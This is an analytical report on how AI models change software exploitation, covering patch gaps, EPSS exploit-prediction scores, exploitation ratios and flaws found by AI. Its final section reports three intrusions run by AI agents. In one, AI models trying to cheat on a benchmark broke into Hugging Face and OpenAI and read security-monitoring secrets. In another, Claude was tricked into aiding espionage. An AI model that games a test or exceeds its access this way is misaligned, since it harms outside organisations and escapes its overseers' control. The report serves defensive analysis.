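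Six successes out of six is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because the sample is small and the attempts were not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox all relied on a second flaw that was not yet public, besides the one revealed by a fix. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. But they don't consider the failure against Chrome strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

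Other developers have reported similar abilities in models they control. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Working out what such a patch changes used to require scarce specialists. When Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models, they could also build some exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and developed 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is 55 exploits for every 100 flaws.

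An attacker may not even need the fix to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer who found an unpatched flaw with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This is a single anecdote, and a maintainer knows better than most attackers where to look. If it holds more generally, though, it undermines the usual embargo on unpatched flaws, because a leaked hint could be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

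These results are new because Epoch AI's model did the work on a well-defended browser, six times in a row, for a price that a small criminal group could afford. Their speed is not new. GLM 5.3 took 12 to 48 hours, which is no faster than some attackers were long before any model could have helped. Metrick and colleagues recorded two flaws in 2018 that attackers exploited within hours of a patch, and nine that came under attack within two days of the publication of exploit or demonstration code.

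If attackers begin to do the same, Mandiant's statistics will probably be misleading. Users have no update to install during the patch gap, so an attack in that period comes before the patch and counts as a zero-day. These attacks would make the average time-to-exploit more negative. Attackers would then appear to have become better at discovering flaws, when many had learned of them from the supplier's own fix.

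### How quickly defenders patch

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so defenders have to install patches sooner to stop attacks that GLM 5.3 can already carry out. But the median patching time has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. If an exploit took two days to build, the median organisation would be exposed for about 41 days, and one that patched twice as fast would still be exposed for nearly three weeks.

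This comparison exaggerates the danger to any one organisation, since few are among an attacker's first targets. It also mixes two kinds of delay, because Verizon's figure measures how long organisations take to install a patch, while Epoch AI's attacks worked before Firefox users had a patch to install. Even a company that patched within an hour would have been just as vulnerable to those attacks.

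Only suppliers can shorten the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix that becomes public the day after one release may wait six days for the next. If an exploit takes two days to build, attackers have four days to use it before any user can install the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend that suppliers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them from test versions to the public release faster.

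Governments can set deadlines for installing available patches, at least for their own agencies. CISA's binding operational directives, including BOD 22-01 from 2021 and the more recent BOD 26-04, are compulsory for US federal civilian agencies but not for private companies. The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws on CISA's list. That is about a third of Verizon's median, but seven times the two days GLM 5.3 had to attack each version of Firefox.

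## What can exploit prediction scores tell a forecaster?

Exploit prediction scores help forecasters guess which known flaws attackers will exploit in the next month, but are much less useful for judging when AI models will become able to exploit those flaws, because they contain no information about what any model can do. The best-known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day how likely it is that somebody will exploit each flaw in the CVE catalogue within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free, and the company Empirical Security maintains the scoring model.

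Defenders use the scores because they can't patch everything. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which companies typically fixed only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. In 2026, Anthropic advised security teams to patch the flaws on CISA's list first and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, according to Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*.

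### How EPSS arrives at a score

EPSS is trained on records of past attacks. For version 3, which has the fullest public description, Jacobs and colleagues used reports from four organisations that run sensors and decoy machines on networks around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of those published by then.

The sensors record attempts whether or not the attempts succeed, so a flaw counts as exploited even if every attack on it fails. If AI raised attackers' success rate without changing which flaws they tried to exploit, the records would look the same.

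Version 3 uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw. About a thousand of them identify the software's supplier, since attackers may prefer widely used products. Others include the flaw's type, age and severity ratings, how often people mention it on Twitter, and whether anyone has published exploit code for it. In training, the model learns which combinations tended to come before recorded attacks. Every day, it applies those patterns to the latest information on each flaw.

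Scores can move quickly as that information changes. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw published on 19 December 2025 whose EPSS probability rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026.

### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a score flagged in advance. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers then exploit. Suppose attackers will exploit 50 out of 1,000 flaws. An organisation flags the 100 flaws with the highest scores, and attackers exploit 40 of these. Coverage is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and efficiency is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Picking 100 flaws at random would catch about five of the 50, for a coverage of 10% and an efficiency of 5%.

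Flagging more flaws usually raises coverage and lowers efficiency. If the organisation flagged 400 flaws and caught 48 of the 50, coverage would be 96% but efficiency only 12%.

The usual alternative to EPSS is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean patching 50.7% of all flaws. That would cover 74.6% of the flaws attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days, but attackers tried to exploit only about 6% of the flaws patched. EPSS achieved roughly the same coverage by flagging only 6% of all flaws, and attackers tried to exploit 47% of those.

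Efficiency also depends on how many flaws people publish. Anthropic has told defenders to expect about ten times as many findings, according to Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine*. If the 1,000 flaws in the example became 10,000 and attackers still exploited only 50, an organisation that flagged the top 10% would flag 1,000 flaws, so its efficiency could not exceed 5%, however good the score was.

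### What the 23% improvement measures

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The first version was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The maintainers have since replaced it four times.

| Version | Year | Variables | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
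| 1 | 2021 | 16 | A simple formula covering the first year after disclosure |
| 2 | 2022 | 1,164 | Machine learning, with a 30-day forecast to match companies' patching cycles |
| 3 | 2023 | 1,477 | More sources of attack data |
| 4 | 2025 | not stated | Attack data now includes malware activity and detections on individual machines |
| 5 | June 2026 | not stated | Better ranking and calibration, and better sorting of published exploit code |

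Anyone could use the first version of EPSS to score a flaw that was not yet public. Since version 2, the maintainers have calculated the scores centrally and only for published CVEs, so EPSS can't score the undisclosed flaws that AI models are now finding.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 23% higher than version 4 on the same data from 4 May 2026, at 0.633 compared with 0.514. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The company doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the area under the precision–recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used to test version 3. That is roughly the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. The 23% is therefore a gain in how well the model ranks flaws overall, and doesn't mean that version 5 catches 23% more of the flaws that attackers exploit.

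Results from different tests are not comparable. Version 3 scored 0.779 in its own paper, up from 0.429 for version 2. Version 4 scored 0.514 in a later test, but this doesn't show that the model had got worse, because that test covered different flaws and years, and the maintainers had changed which detections count as exploitation. Version 4 was also more than a year old by then, which may explain some of the difference.

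### From 30 days to a year

A forecaster often needs to look further ahead than 30 days. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert a 30-day probability *p* with this formula:

probability within a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30)

A year contains about 12.17 periods of 30 days. If *p* is 1%, the chance that nobody exploits the flaw in one period is 0.99, and the chance that nobody exploits it all year is 0.99^12.17, or about 0.885. The one-year probability of exploitation is therefore about 11.5%.

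The formula assumes that the risk stays constant and that the periods are independent. Hellsten and colleagues call assuming a constant score naive. If the 30-day risk fell from 1% to 0.1% after three periods because attackers lost interest, the one-year probability would be only about 3.9%.

Independence fails if flaws with the same score carry different risks. Suppose that one in ten flaws scored at 1% has a 10% risk in each period and the rest have none. Attackers would then exploit about 7.2% of the group within a year, well below the 11.5% that independence implies. The same problem affects estimates of how often AI models succeed after repeated attempts.

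### Looking backwards with NIST's metric

The US standards agency NIST published a metric in 2025 that uses similar arithmetic to look at the past. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimate the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. They take the flaw's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since it was first scored, and combine the scores like this:

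LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The last score is scaled down if the last period is incomplete. In one example, a flaw in a WordPress add-on usually scored around 5% and never scored above 16% in 20 periods, but its LEV was 70% because many small risks had added up.

Mell and Spring treat the result as a minimum because they expect EPSS to underestimate the risk from flaws that attackers have already exploited. The EPSS maintainers found that including past detections made the model worse at predicting new attacks, so they left them out. They advise people to rely on evidence of exploitation over the score when it is available. Mell and Spring overstate the problem when they call the model "blind" to past exploitation, since version 3 used inclusion on CISA's list as an input.

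Adding up LEV across all 273,979 flaws gives an estimate that attackers have exploited 14.6% of them. For flaws published since March 2023, the estimate is only 1.5%, partly because attackers have had less time to exploit them and partly because the estimates for older flaws rely on incomplete scores from weaker versions of EPSS.

Nobody knows LEV's margin of error, because the data needed to test it is not public. Even with a threshold as low as 10%, LEV picks out less than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. LEV is also calculated from EPSS scores, so if AI helped attackers exploit flaws with low EPSS scores, those flaws would have a low LEV too.

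### Predicting whether an exploit will exist

EPSS and LEV concern attackers' behaviour, which depends on their goals and opportunities as well as their skill. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) instead predicted whether anyone would develop a functional exploit, meaning one that does all the damage the flaw allows. Developing one depends mainly on technical difficulty, so this prediction is closer to a forecast of AI capability.

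The study used 103,137 flaws published up to March 2020. Of the flaws its method flagged one month after disclosure, 86% had a functional exploit, compared with 49% for existing metrics. These figures count exploits whether or not an attacker used them.

Much of the improvement came from analyzing the demonstration code that researchers publish to prove a flaw is real. This code often only crashes the program, so predicting exploits from its existence alone produced many false alarms. The code's complexity was a better predictor, because a flaw that is complicated to trigger is usually hard to exploit fully.

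Suciu and colleagues found these patterns in exploits that people wrote before capable AI models existed. Most models in ExploitBench also failed at turning a crash into a working exploit, but the newest models have become much better at it. If that step becomes easy, even complicated flaws will have exploits, and a method trained on the old patterns will predict too few of them.

A second problem is that a flaw with no known exploit may have a secret one. The method still worked well when evidence of about 20% of exploits was missing. AI could raise that share by letting more people build exploits privately.

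### How the scores do in independent tests

EPSS does much worse in independent tests than in its maintainers' own, mainly because the testers count exploitation differently.

| Test of EPSS version 4 | What counts as exploitation | Flaws flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | Attempts detected within 30 days | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws published March–December 2025 | Addition to CISA's list within 180 days | 5% | 40% | 0.83% |
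| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws published January–March 2026 | Addition to CISA's list within 180 days | 5% | 27% | 0.40% |

Martinuz and Ceravolo looked up each flaw's scores 30 days after publication and left out flaws that CISA had already listed. Of the 38,368 flaws from 2025 in their study, CISA later listed only 40. Flagging the top 5% by EPSS, or 1,919 flaws, caught 16 of these. Flagging the top 5% by severity caught five, and a random choice would have caught about two. The efficiency of EPSS, meaning the share of flagged flaws that CISA later listed, was only 0.8%, mostly because CISA lists so few flaws. Even a perfect score would have had an efficiency of only 2.1%.

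Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, found a similar effect with EPSS version 3. Its efficiency was 4.9% when they counted exploitation reported by security vendors, compared with 45.5% in earlier research.

Among flaws published in early 2026, EPSS caught three of the 11 that CISA later listed, and severity scores caught four. Eleven flaws are too few to show that AI had made attacks harder to predict. If EPSS's true coverage were still 40%, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time. The one-flaw lead for severity scores also depended on how ties were broken. The last 589 places had to be filled from 1,434 flaws with a severity of exactly 9.8, and a different choice among them could have given a total anywhere from one to five.

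Two other studies looked at the EPSS scores that flaws had before or when CISA listed them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) checked monthly scores for 1,226 listed flaws. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. SCADA StrangeLove's blog post *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) covered 245 flaws that CISA listed in 2025. About 83% had a score when listed. A threshold of 1% would have caught about a third of the 245, and a threshold of 10% about a fifth. These figures are rough, since the post also has a 10% threshold missing only half of the flaws, which conflicts with catching a fifth.

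Koscinski and colleagues rightly conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation with high confidence, but 50% is a demanding threshold for a rare event. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and a score of 1%, attackers will exploit about 100 of them. All 100 will have had low scores, even though every score was correct. The studies do show that a low score is poor evidence that a particular flaw is safe.

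Scoring systems also rank flaws differently. Koscinski and colleagues compared EPSS and CVSS with a decision tree used by CISA and a machine-learning index of exploitability. They applied all four to flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months in 2024, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system. One reason is that CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely someone is to try to use it soon.

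Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement among four systems when they applied them to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. Equipment in power substations tends to have very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. Those scores could badly mislead someone worried about attacks on infrastructure, since a state or a terrorist group might not care about profit.

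### What the scores miss about AI

EPSS ranks software flaws rather than AI models. If a new model could suddenly exploit thousands more flaws, their scores would change only after an EPSS input changed, such as the amount of published exploit code or online discussion.

A low EPSS score doesn't mean that a flaw is hard for an AI model to exploit. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) tested AI agents on 603 known flaws, using small applications built for the purpose. The agents succeeded on about 68% of them, whether the EPSS score was high or low. But most failures happened because the system couldn't build a working test application. When the application worked, the agents succeeded 96.5% of the time, which left little variation in difficulty for EPSS to predict. Merely triggering a flaw could also count as success, and the tests left out the memory flaws in C and C++ programs that many browser and operating-system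 exploits rely on.

Some security leaders argue that EPSS relies on lagging data and is already obsolete, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*. The criticism is strongest for flaws that were so hard to exploit that attackers ignored them. EPSS would have learned to give such flaws low scores. If AI makes them easy to exploit, the scores could stay low until sensors record enough new attacks. The sensors mostly look for known attack patterns, so they may also miss quiet or unusual attacks.

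AI-written exploit code could distort the scores too. In version 3, published exploit code is a yes-or-no input, and Shaikh points out that EPSS doesn't check whether the code works. Suppose 1,000 flaws have public exploit code and attackers exploit 100 of them, or 10%. People then use AI to publish code for another 9,000 flaws. Most of the new code doesn't work, and attackers exploit 45 of these flaws. Attackers have then exploited 145 of the 10,000 flaws with public code, or 1.45%.

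At first, EPSS would score many of the 9,000 flaws too high. After retraining, it would give public code less weight, and might then score flaws with working code too low. Version 5 should reduce this problem because it is better at identifying which published code signals a higher risk. Empirical Security hasn't reported how well version 5 does this when faced with large amounts of convincing but broken code.

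### What a rise in forecast errors would show

If EPSS is well calibrated, adding up its probabilities for all flaws gives the expected number that attackers will try to exploit in the next 30 days. Suppose the total is 10,000, but sensors detect attempts against 13,000 flaws, and the gap persists for months. That would show that the patterns EPSS had learned no longer held, but not that AI was responsible.

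Other changes could produce the same gap. A criminal group might start scanning the internet for thousands of old flaws, or the sensor operators might add new equipment. The number of flaws counted as exploited could also have risen when the maintainers added malware activity in version 4, even if attackers behaved the same way. Errors concentrated among flaws that are hard to exploit and have no public exploit code would point more strongly to AI, but skilled human attackers could cause those too.

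Even if exploit prediction scores stayed accurate, AI could still be helping attackers. It might help more people attack flaws that already have high scores, turn failed attempts into successful ones, or find flaws that have no CVE. These changes wouldn't necessarily make the scores less accurate.

The maintainers retrain the model to keep up with changing attacks. *Introducing EPSS v4* says that version 3 had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over two years but still easily beat version 2. This suggests that attackers' habits changed slowly between 2023 and 2025. However, most of that period came before AI models could reliably write working exploits, so the slow decline is weak evidence about how quickly habits will change now.

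The public version of the model changes less often than the daily scores suggest, although Shimizu and Hashimoto describe the model as regularly retrained. Every score file that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, from March 2025 to April 2026, carried the identifier of the same March 2025 model. The daily updates apparently added new information about each flaw without changing what the model had learned about attackers. Version 5 replaced that model after 15 months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI models can complete would have grown about ninefold in that time.

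Retraining also requires records of past attacks, so it can help EPSS catch up with AI-assisted attacks but can't help it predict the first ones. It also makes changes in attackers' behaviour harder to measure, because errors shrink each time a new version learns the latest patterns. Measuring those changes requires running an old version on new data. Empirical Security did this when it tested version 4 on data from May 2026, but version 5 also used better modelling techniques, so the 23% gap between the two versions isn't a measure of how much attackers had changed.

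## How often does the ability to exploit turn into real attacks?

By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers, although about a quarter had public exploit code or details. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell in the first half of 2026, while AI tools were finding many new flaws. Yet over three days in August and September 2026, one attacker using an open-weight model broke into print servers at 395 organisations. Attackers can exploit a small share of flaws and still have many victims, because a single flaw can affect any number of organisations.

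### From published flaw to observed attack

A flaw can go through four stages. First, somebody publishes it, usually with a CVE number. Second, somebody may release demonstration code, which often only crashes the program. The third stage is a reliable exploit, which works repeatedly and on different versions of the software. Security companies call such an exploit "weaponised". The last stage is observed use, when somebody finds evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

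The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) has the best recent counts for all four stages. The counts cover flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, as of 31 December 2025.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 40,085 | 100% |
| Exploit code or details available | 10,480 | 26% |
| Weaponised exploit known to VulnCheck | 248 | 0.6% |
| Observed exploitation | 422 | 1.1% |

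Attackers exploited more flaws than VulnCheck had weaponised exploits for, so the exploited flaws in the table aren't a subset of those with weaponised exploits. At least 174 of the 422 exploited flaws had no weaponised exploit on record. In those cases attackers either used simpler code or had a private exploit. Ransomware groups, which lock up or steal data and demand payment, exploited 39 of the 422 flaws, and a third of those 39 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

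The weaponisation rate of 0.6% mostly reflects what security companies chose to build. VulnCheck counted 417 new weaponised exploits in 2025, including some for older flaws. About 70% were available only privately or in commercial products, and VulnCheck's own staff wrote 77% of the commercial ones, so the company wrote roughly half of the exploits it counted. The rate would rise if VulnCheck hired more exploit writers, even if the danger stayed the same, and it leaves out any exploits that criminals build with AI and keep private, however many there are.

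For the same reason, VulnCheck's rate can't be compared with results such as OpenAI's, whose GPT-6 Cyber built 55 exploits for every 100 Linux flaws it reproduced. OpenAI measured what a model can do when given the task, while VulnCheck counted only the cases where someone had chosen to do it and the company could see the result.

It is harder to explain why attackers used only 1% of the flaws when code or details existed for 26%. Perhaps they already had all the flaws they needed, and most of the rest were in software that few people run. Or perhaps the code wasn't good enough, since over 98% of the exploits VulnCheck tracked were demonstrations. AI that turns demonstrations into reliable exploits would change a lot if poor code was the obstacle, but little otherwise.

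Some evidence supports the first explanation, because attackers concentrate on a few very common targets. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular set of tools for building websites, became public in early December 2025. It had 236 public exploits by the end of the month, and VulnCheck's decoy machines had recorded more than 26,000 attempts to exploit it by late January. But attackers may also concentrate on such flaws because working exploits for them are easy to get, so the 2025 counts can't show whether the first explanation is right.

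The older attack data behind EPSS version 3 show a higher rate of use, 6.4%, but they cover more than six years and include failed attempts. VulnCheck's 1% covers at most the first twelve months after a flaw is published, and less than one month for flaws published in December, so that figure will grow.

### Exploit code that doesn't work

VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for the 10,480 flaws in the second row of the table. The number of flaws that had exploits in the year they were published was 16.5% higher than in 2024, which implies about 9,000 in 2024. VulnCheck (2026) links much of the growth to AI-generated demonstration code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading.

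React2Shell is again the best-known example. The first code to circulate was labelled a "real working" demonstration but did not exploit the flaw. Defenders at many organisations spent time on it, and some copied it into their own publications. Condon and colleagues also describe a supposed exploit for the database software Redis that had 321 stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", even though its key functions only wrote messages to a log.

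VulnCheck's staff review exploits and try to block fake ones, so their total is more reliable than a raw count of what is online. It still includes written details as well as code, and it doesn't show how many of the 10,480 flaws a novice could exploit using what is public.

Some of this broken code probably comes from models that are willing to write exploits but can't write working ones. As models improve, more of the published code will work. This series counts published exploits whether or not they work, so the share that work could rise from 10% to 90% without changing the count.

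### Why the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell

VulnCheck's other measure is the ratio of KEVs to CVEs, which is the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in a period divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

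The latest fall happened even though attackers exploited more flaws. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45% to about 35,000. Working backwards, the previous six months had about 450 additions and 24,000 new CVEs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people publish 20,000 flaws in one period and attackers start exploiting 400 of them, or 2%. In the next period, AI helps researchers publish 50,000 flaws, and attackers start exploiting 600. The share exploited falls to 1.2%, even though attackers are exploiting 50% more flaws. If the average number of victims per exploited flaw also rises from 100 to 300, the total number of victims rises from 40,000 to 180,000. Neither the share nor the count of exploited flaws would show most of that increase.

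The ratio also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the added flaws are old. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation.

Garrity also separately counts the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, which avoids this problem. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in the same periods of 2024 and 2025. Their share of new CVEs fell from roughly 0.8% in early 2025 to just under 0.6%. But organisations running the affected software had about as many urgent flaws to deal with as before, and more unimportant ones to sort through.

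Both numbers in the ratio also depend on how flaws are recorded. VulnCheck added about 15% more flaws to its list in 2025 than in 2024, partly because it had found new sources of evidence. In 2024, companies that protect WordPress websites began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons, and the number of exploited CVEs rose too. Organizations also differ in which flaws they record. VulnCheck's decoys detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

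### Flaws that AI found

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Garrity checked whether attackers then exploited the flaws that AI had found. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a wider list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the two lists, or 1.3%.

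Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are about as likely to be exploited as any others, since attackers exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall ratio of 1.4%. But the overall ratio includes old flaws. Between about 190 and 350 flaws were both published and exploited in the first half of 2026, or 0.5% to 1% of the CVEs published in that time. If the 1,061 flaws were all equally new, attackers exploited them slightly more often than other new flaws. The sample is too small to be sure, because 14 cases are compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 2.2%.

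In Garrity's figures for Anthropic alone, 126 of the 23,019 reported findings had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. The meaningful fraction is one in 126, again about 1%, because Garrity matched CVE numbers against records of attacks and more than 99% of the findings had no CVE number. Most outsiders also couldn't have known about those findings. One case is very weak evidence of the true rate.

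Garrity also criticises Anthropic for the gap between findings and CVEs. The company's public ledger had stayed at its original 1,611 entries since May, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy. Until Anthropic publishes more, nobody outside the company can check how many of the 23,019 findings are serious.

Even with complete disclosure, flaws found by defenders would be a poor sample of what attackers can do with AI. Defenders tell the supplier, who normally fixes the flaw before it becomes public. A low exploitation rate may therefore mean that the programme worked, so it does not show that the flaws were harmless.

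Attackers don't request CVE numbers for the flaws they find. The Next Web describes a criminal group that had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw and was planning to use it on a large scale. Google discovered the flaw and worked with the vendor to fix it before the attack began. If Google had missed it, the flaw might have been added to VulnCheck's list as a zero-day with nothing to show that AI had found it.

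Lists of AI-found flaws also leave out attacks in which AI exploits a flaw that a person found. In the print-server campaign described below, the attacker's agents started from the supplier's published security advice. That campaign is one of the clearest cases of AI-run exploitation so far, but such a list would include it only if AI had also discovered the flaw.

Disclosure can also help attackers. VulnCheck recounts that Naveen Sunkavally, a security researcher, found a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ software with Claude's help, and that attackers later exploited it. The fix made the software safer, but users who were slow to install it faced an attack that might not otherwise have happened.

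### Has the danger been overstated?

Garrity describes AI-assisted discovery and the abilities of the leading models as "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", with an impact that has been "real but modest". He expects that giving defenders access to advanced models will, for now, help them more than it helps attackers. Condon and colleagues report figures that fit his view. In 2025, the number of new flaws linked to named state-sponsored groups fell by 13%, and the number linked to ransomware fell by 25%.

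The usual reply is that evidence of exploitation arrives late. Of the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026, 304 (61%) had been public for more than a month before the first sign of an attack. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that none of the big AI bug-hunting programmes ran for the whole half-year. Project Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Condon and colleagues add that investigators often take months to name the group behind an attack, if they ever do, so the falls in 2025 may shrink.

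Because of this delay, the number of exploited AI-found flaws could eventually rise from 14 to about 36, or 3.4% of the 1,061. This rough estimate assumes that 39% of eventual exploitation shows up in the first month and that the flaws had been public for about a month. The true figure is probably lower, because some had been public for longer.

However, flaws that people found without AI in May had also been public for only a month by the end of June. More of those will turn out to be exploited too, so the delay is a reason to expect both rates to rise, but it doesn't suggest that AI-found flaws are worse.

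Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled during 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. Attackers value such flaws, so the new disclosures are less likely to be mostly unimportant. However, attackers may want a flaw without having used it, and exploitation counts include only flaws they have used.

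Disclosures also kept growing after Garrity's data ended. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 206 flaws in June, then a record, and 622 in July. If attackers can use only a limited number of flaws at a time, the growth in disclosures alone will keep lowering the ratio of KEVs to CVEs.

Garrity's data are therefore good evidence against the fear that a surge in AI-found flaws would quickly lead to a surge in exploited ones, which had not happened by June 2026. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who use AI to carry out the attack itself.

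### Three intrusions by AI agents

Investigators have documented three large cases in which AI agents did most or all of the work of breaking in.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Print servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Detected September 2025, disclosed November 2025 | July 2026 | 31 August to 2 September 2026 |
| Who was behind it | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's own models, during a test | A likely Russian-speaking attacker |
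| Scale | About 30 targets, few successes | One company's internal systems, plus some accounts elsewhere | At least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries |
| Model | Claude, a closed commercial model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | A DeepSeek open-weight model |
| Human direction | People chose targets and made perhaps 4–6 key decisions per campaign | Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face | One attacker prepared the campaign, then hundreds of agents ran it |

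*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first case. The attackers tricked Claude into helping them attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The attacks succeeded in only "a small number of cases", and Anthropic doesn't say how many. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

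An attack might have succeeded without AI even if AI did 90% of the work. A state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people to do the same tasks. Claude gave this group speed and labour, and the 4–6 decisions left to humans may have needed the most skill. The case shows that a capable attacker found the model worth using, but it is weaker evidence about novices.

In the second case, the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to publish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish. The company recorded more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with public models or datasets.

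Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The unreleased research model did most of the damage.

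The agents also broke into OpenAI. Starting on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring.

The targets were real companies with working security teams, so this case is strong evidence of capability. It is poor evidence of how often criminals succeed, though, because no malicious user was involved and no criminal had access to models set up this way. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it applies to public versions, and one of the two models was never meant for release.

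It also shows how much the public record depends on disclosure by AI developers. A developer can search its own logs, as OpenAI did, but no developer has logs of an attacker running an open-weight model on private machines.

The print-server campaign did involve such a model, but the investigators happened to be watching the attacker. GreyNoise, a company that runs a worldwide network of sensors to study attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's machines since early July. On 27 August, the supplier of PaperCut, a print-management program, published a security advisory. The attacker started work on 31 August with an empty workspace and broke into a real server just under four hours later. The next day, once the full campaign had started, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

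The success rate depended heavily on how success is defined, as it does in AISI's test networks. The agents broke into 440 servers, collected login details from 280 of them and extracted deeper system secrets from 147. They took full control of the organisation's network in only 12 cases, or 2.7%. The attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last observed the campaign, so the other 428 can't all be counted as failures. The full takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes.

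A commercial web firewall stopped the attack in at least one case, and GreyNoise concludes that standard precautions remain worthwhile against AI-run attacks.

The attacker didn't fully control the agents either. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries. GreyNoise isn't certain why the agents ignored the list.

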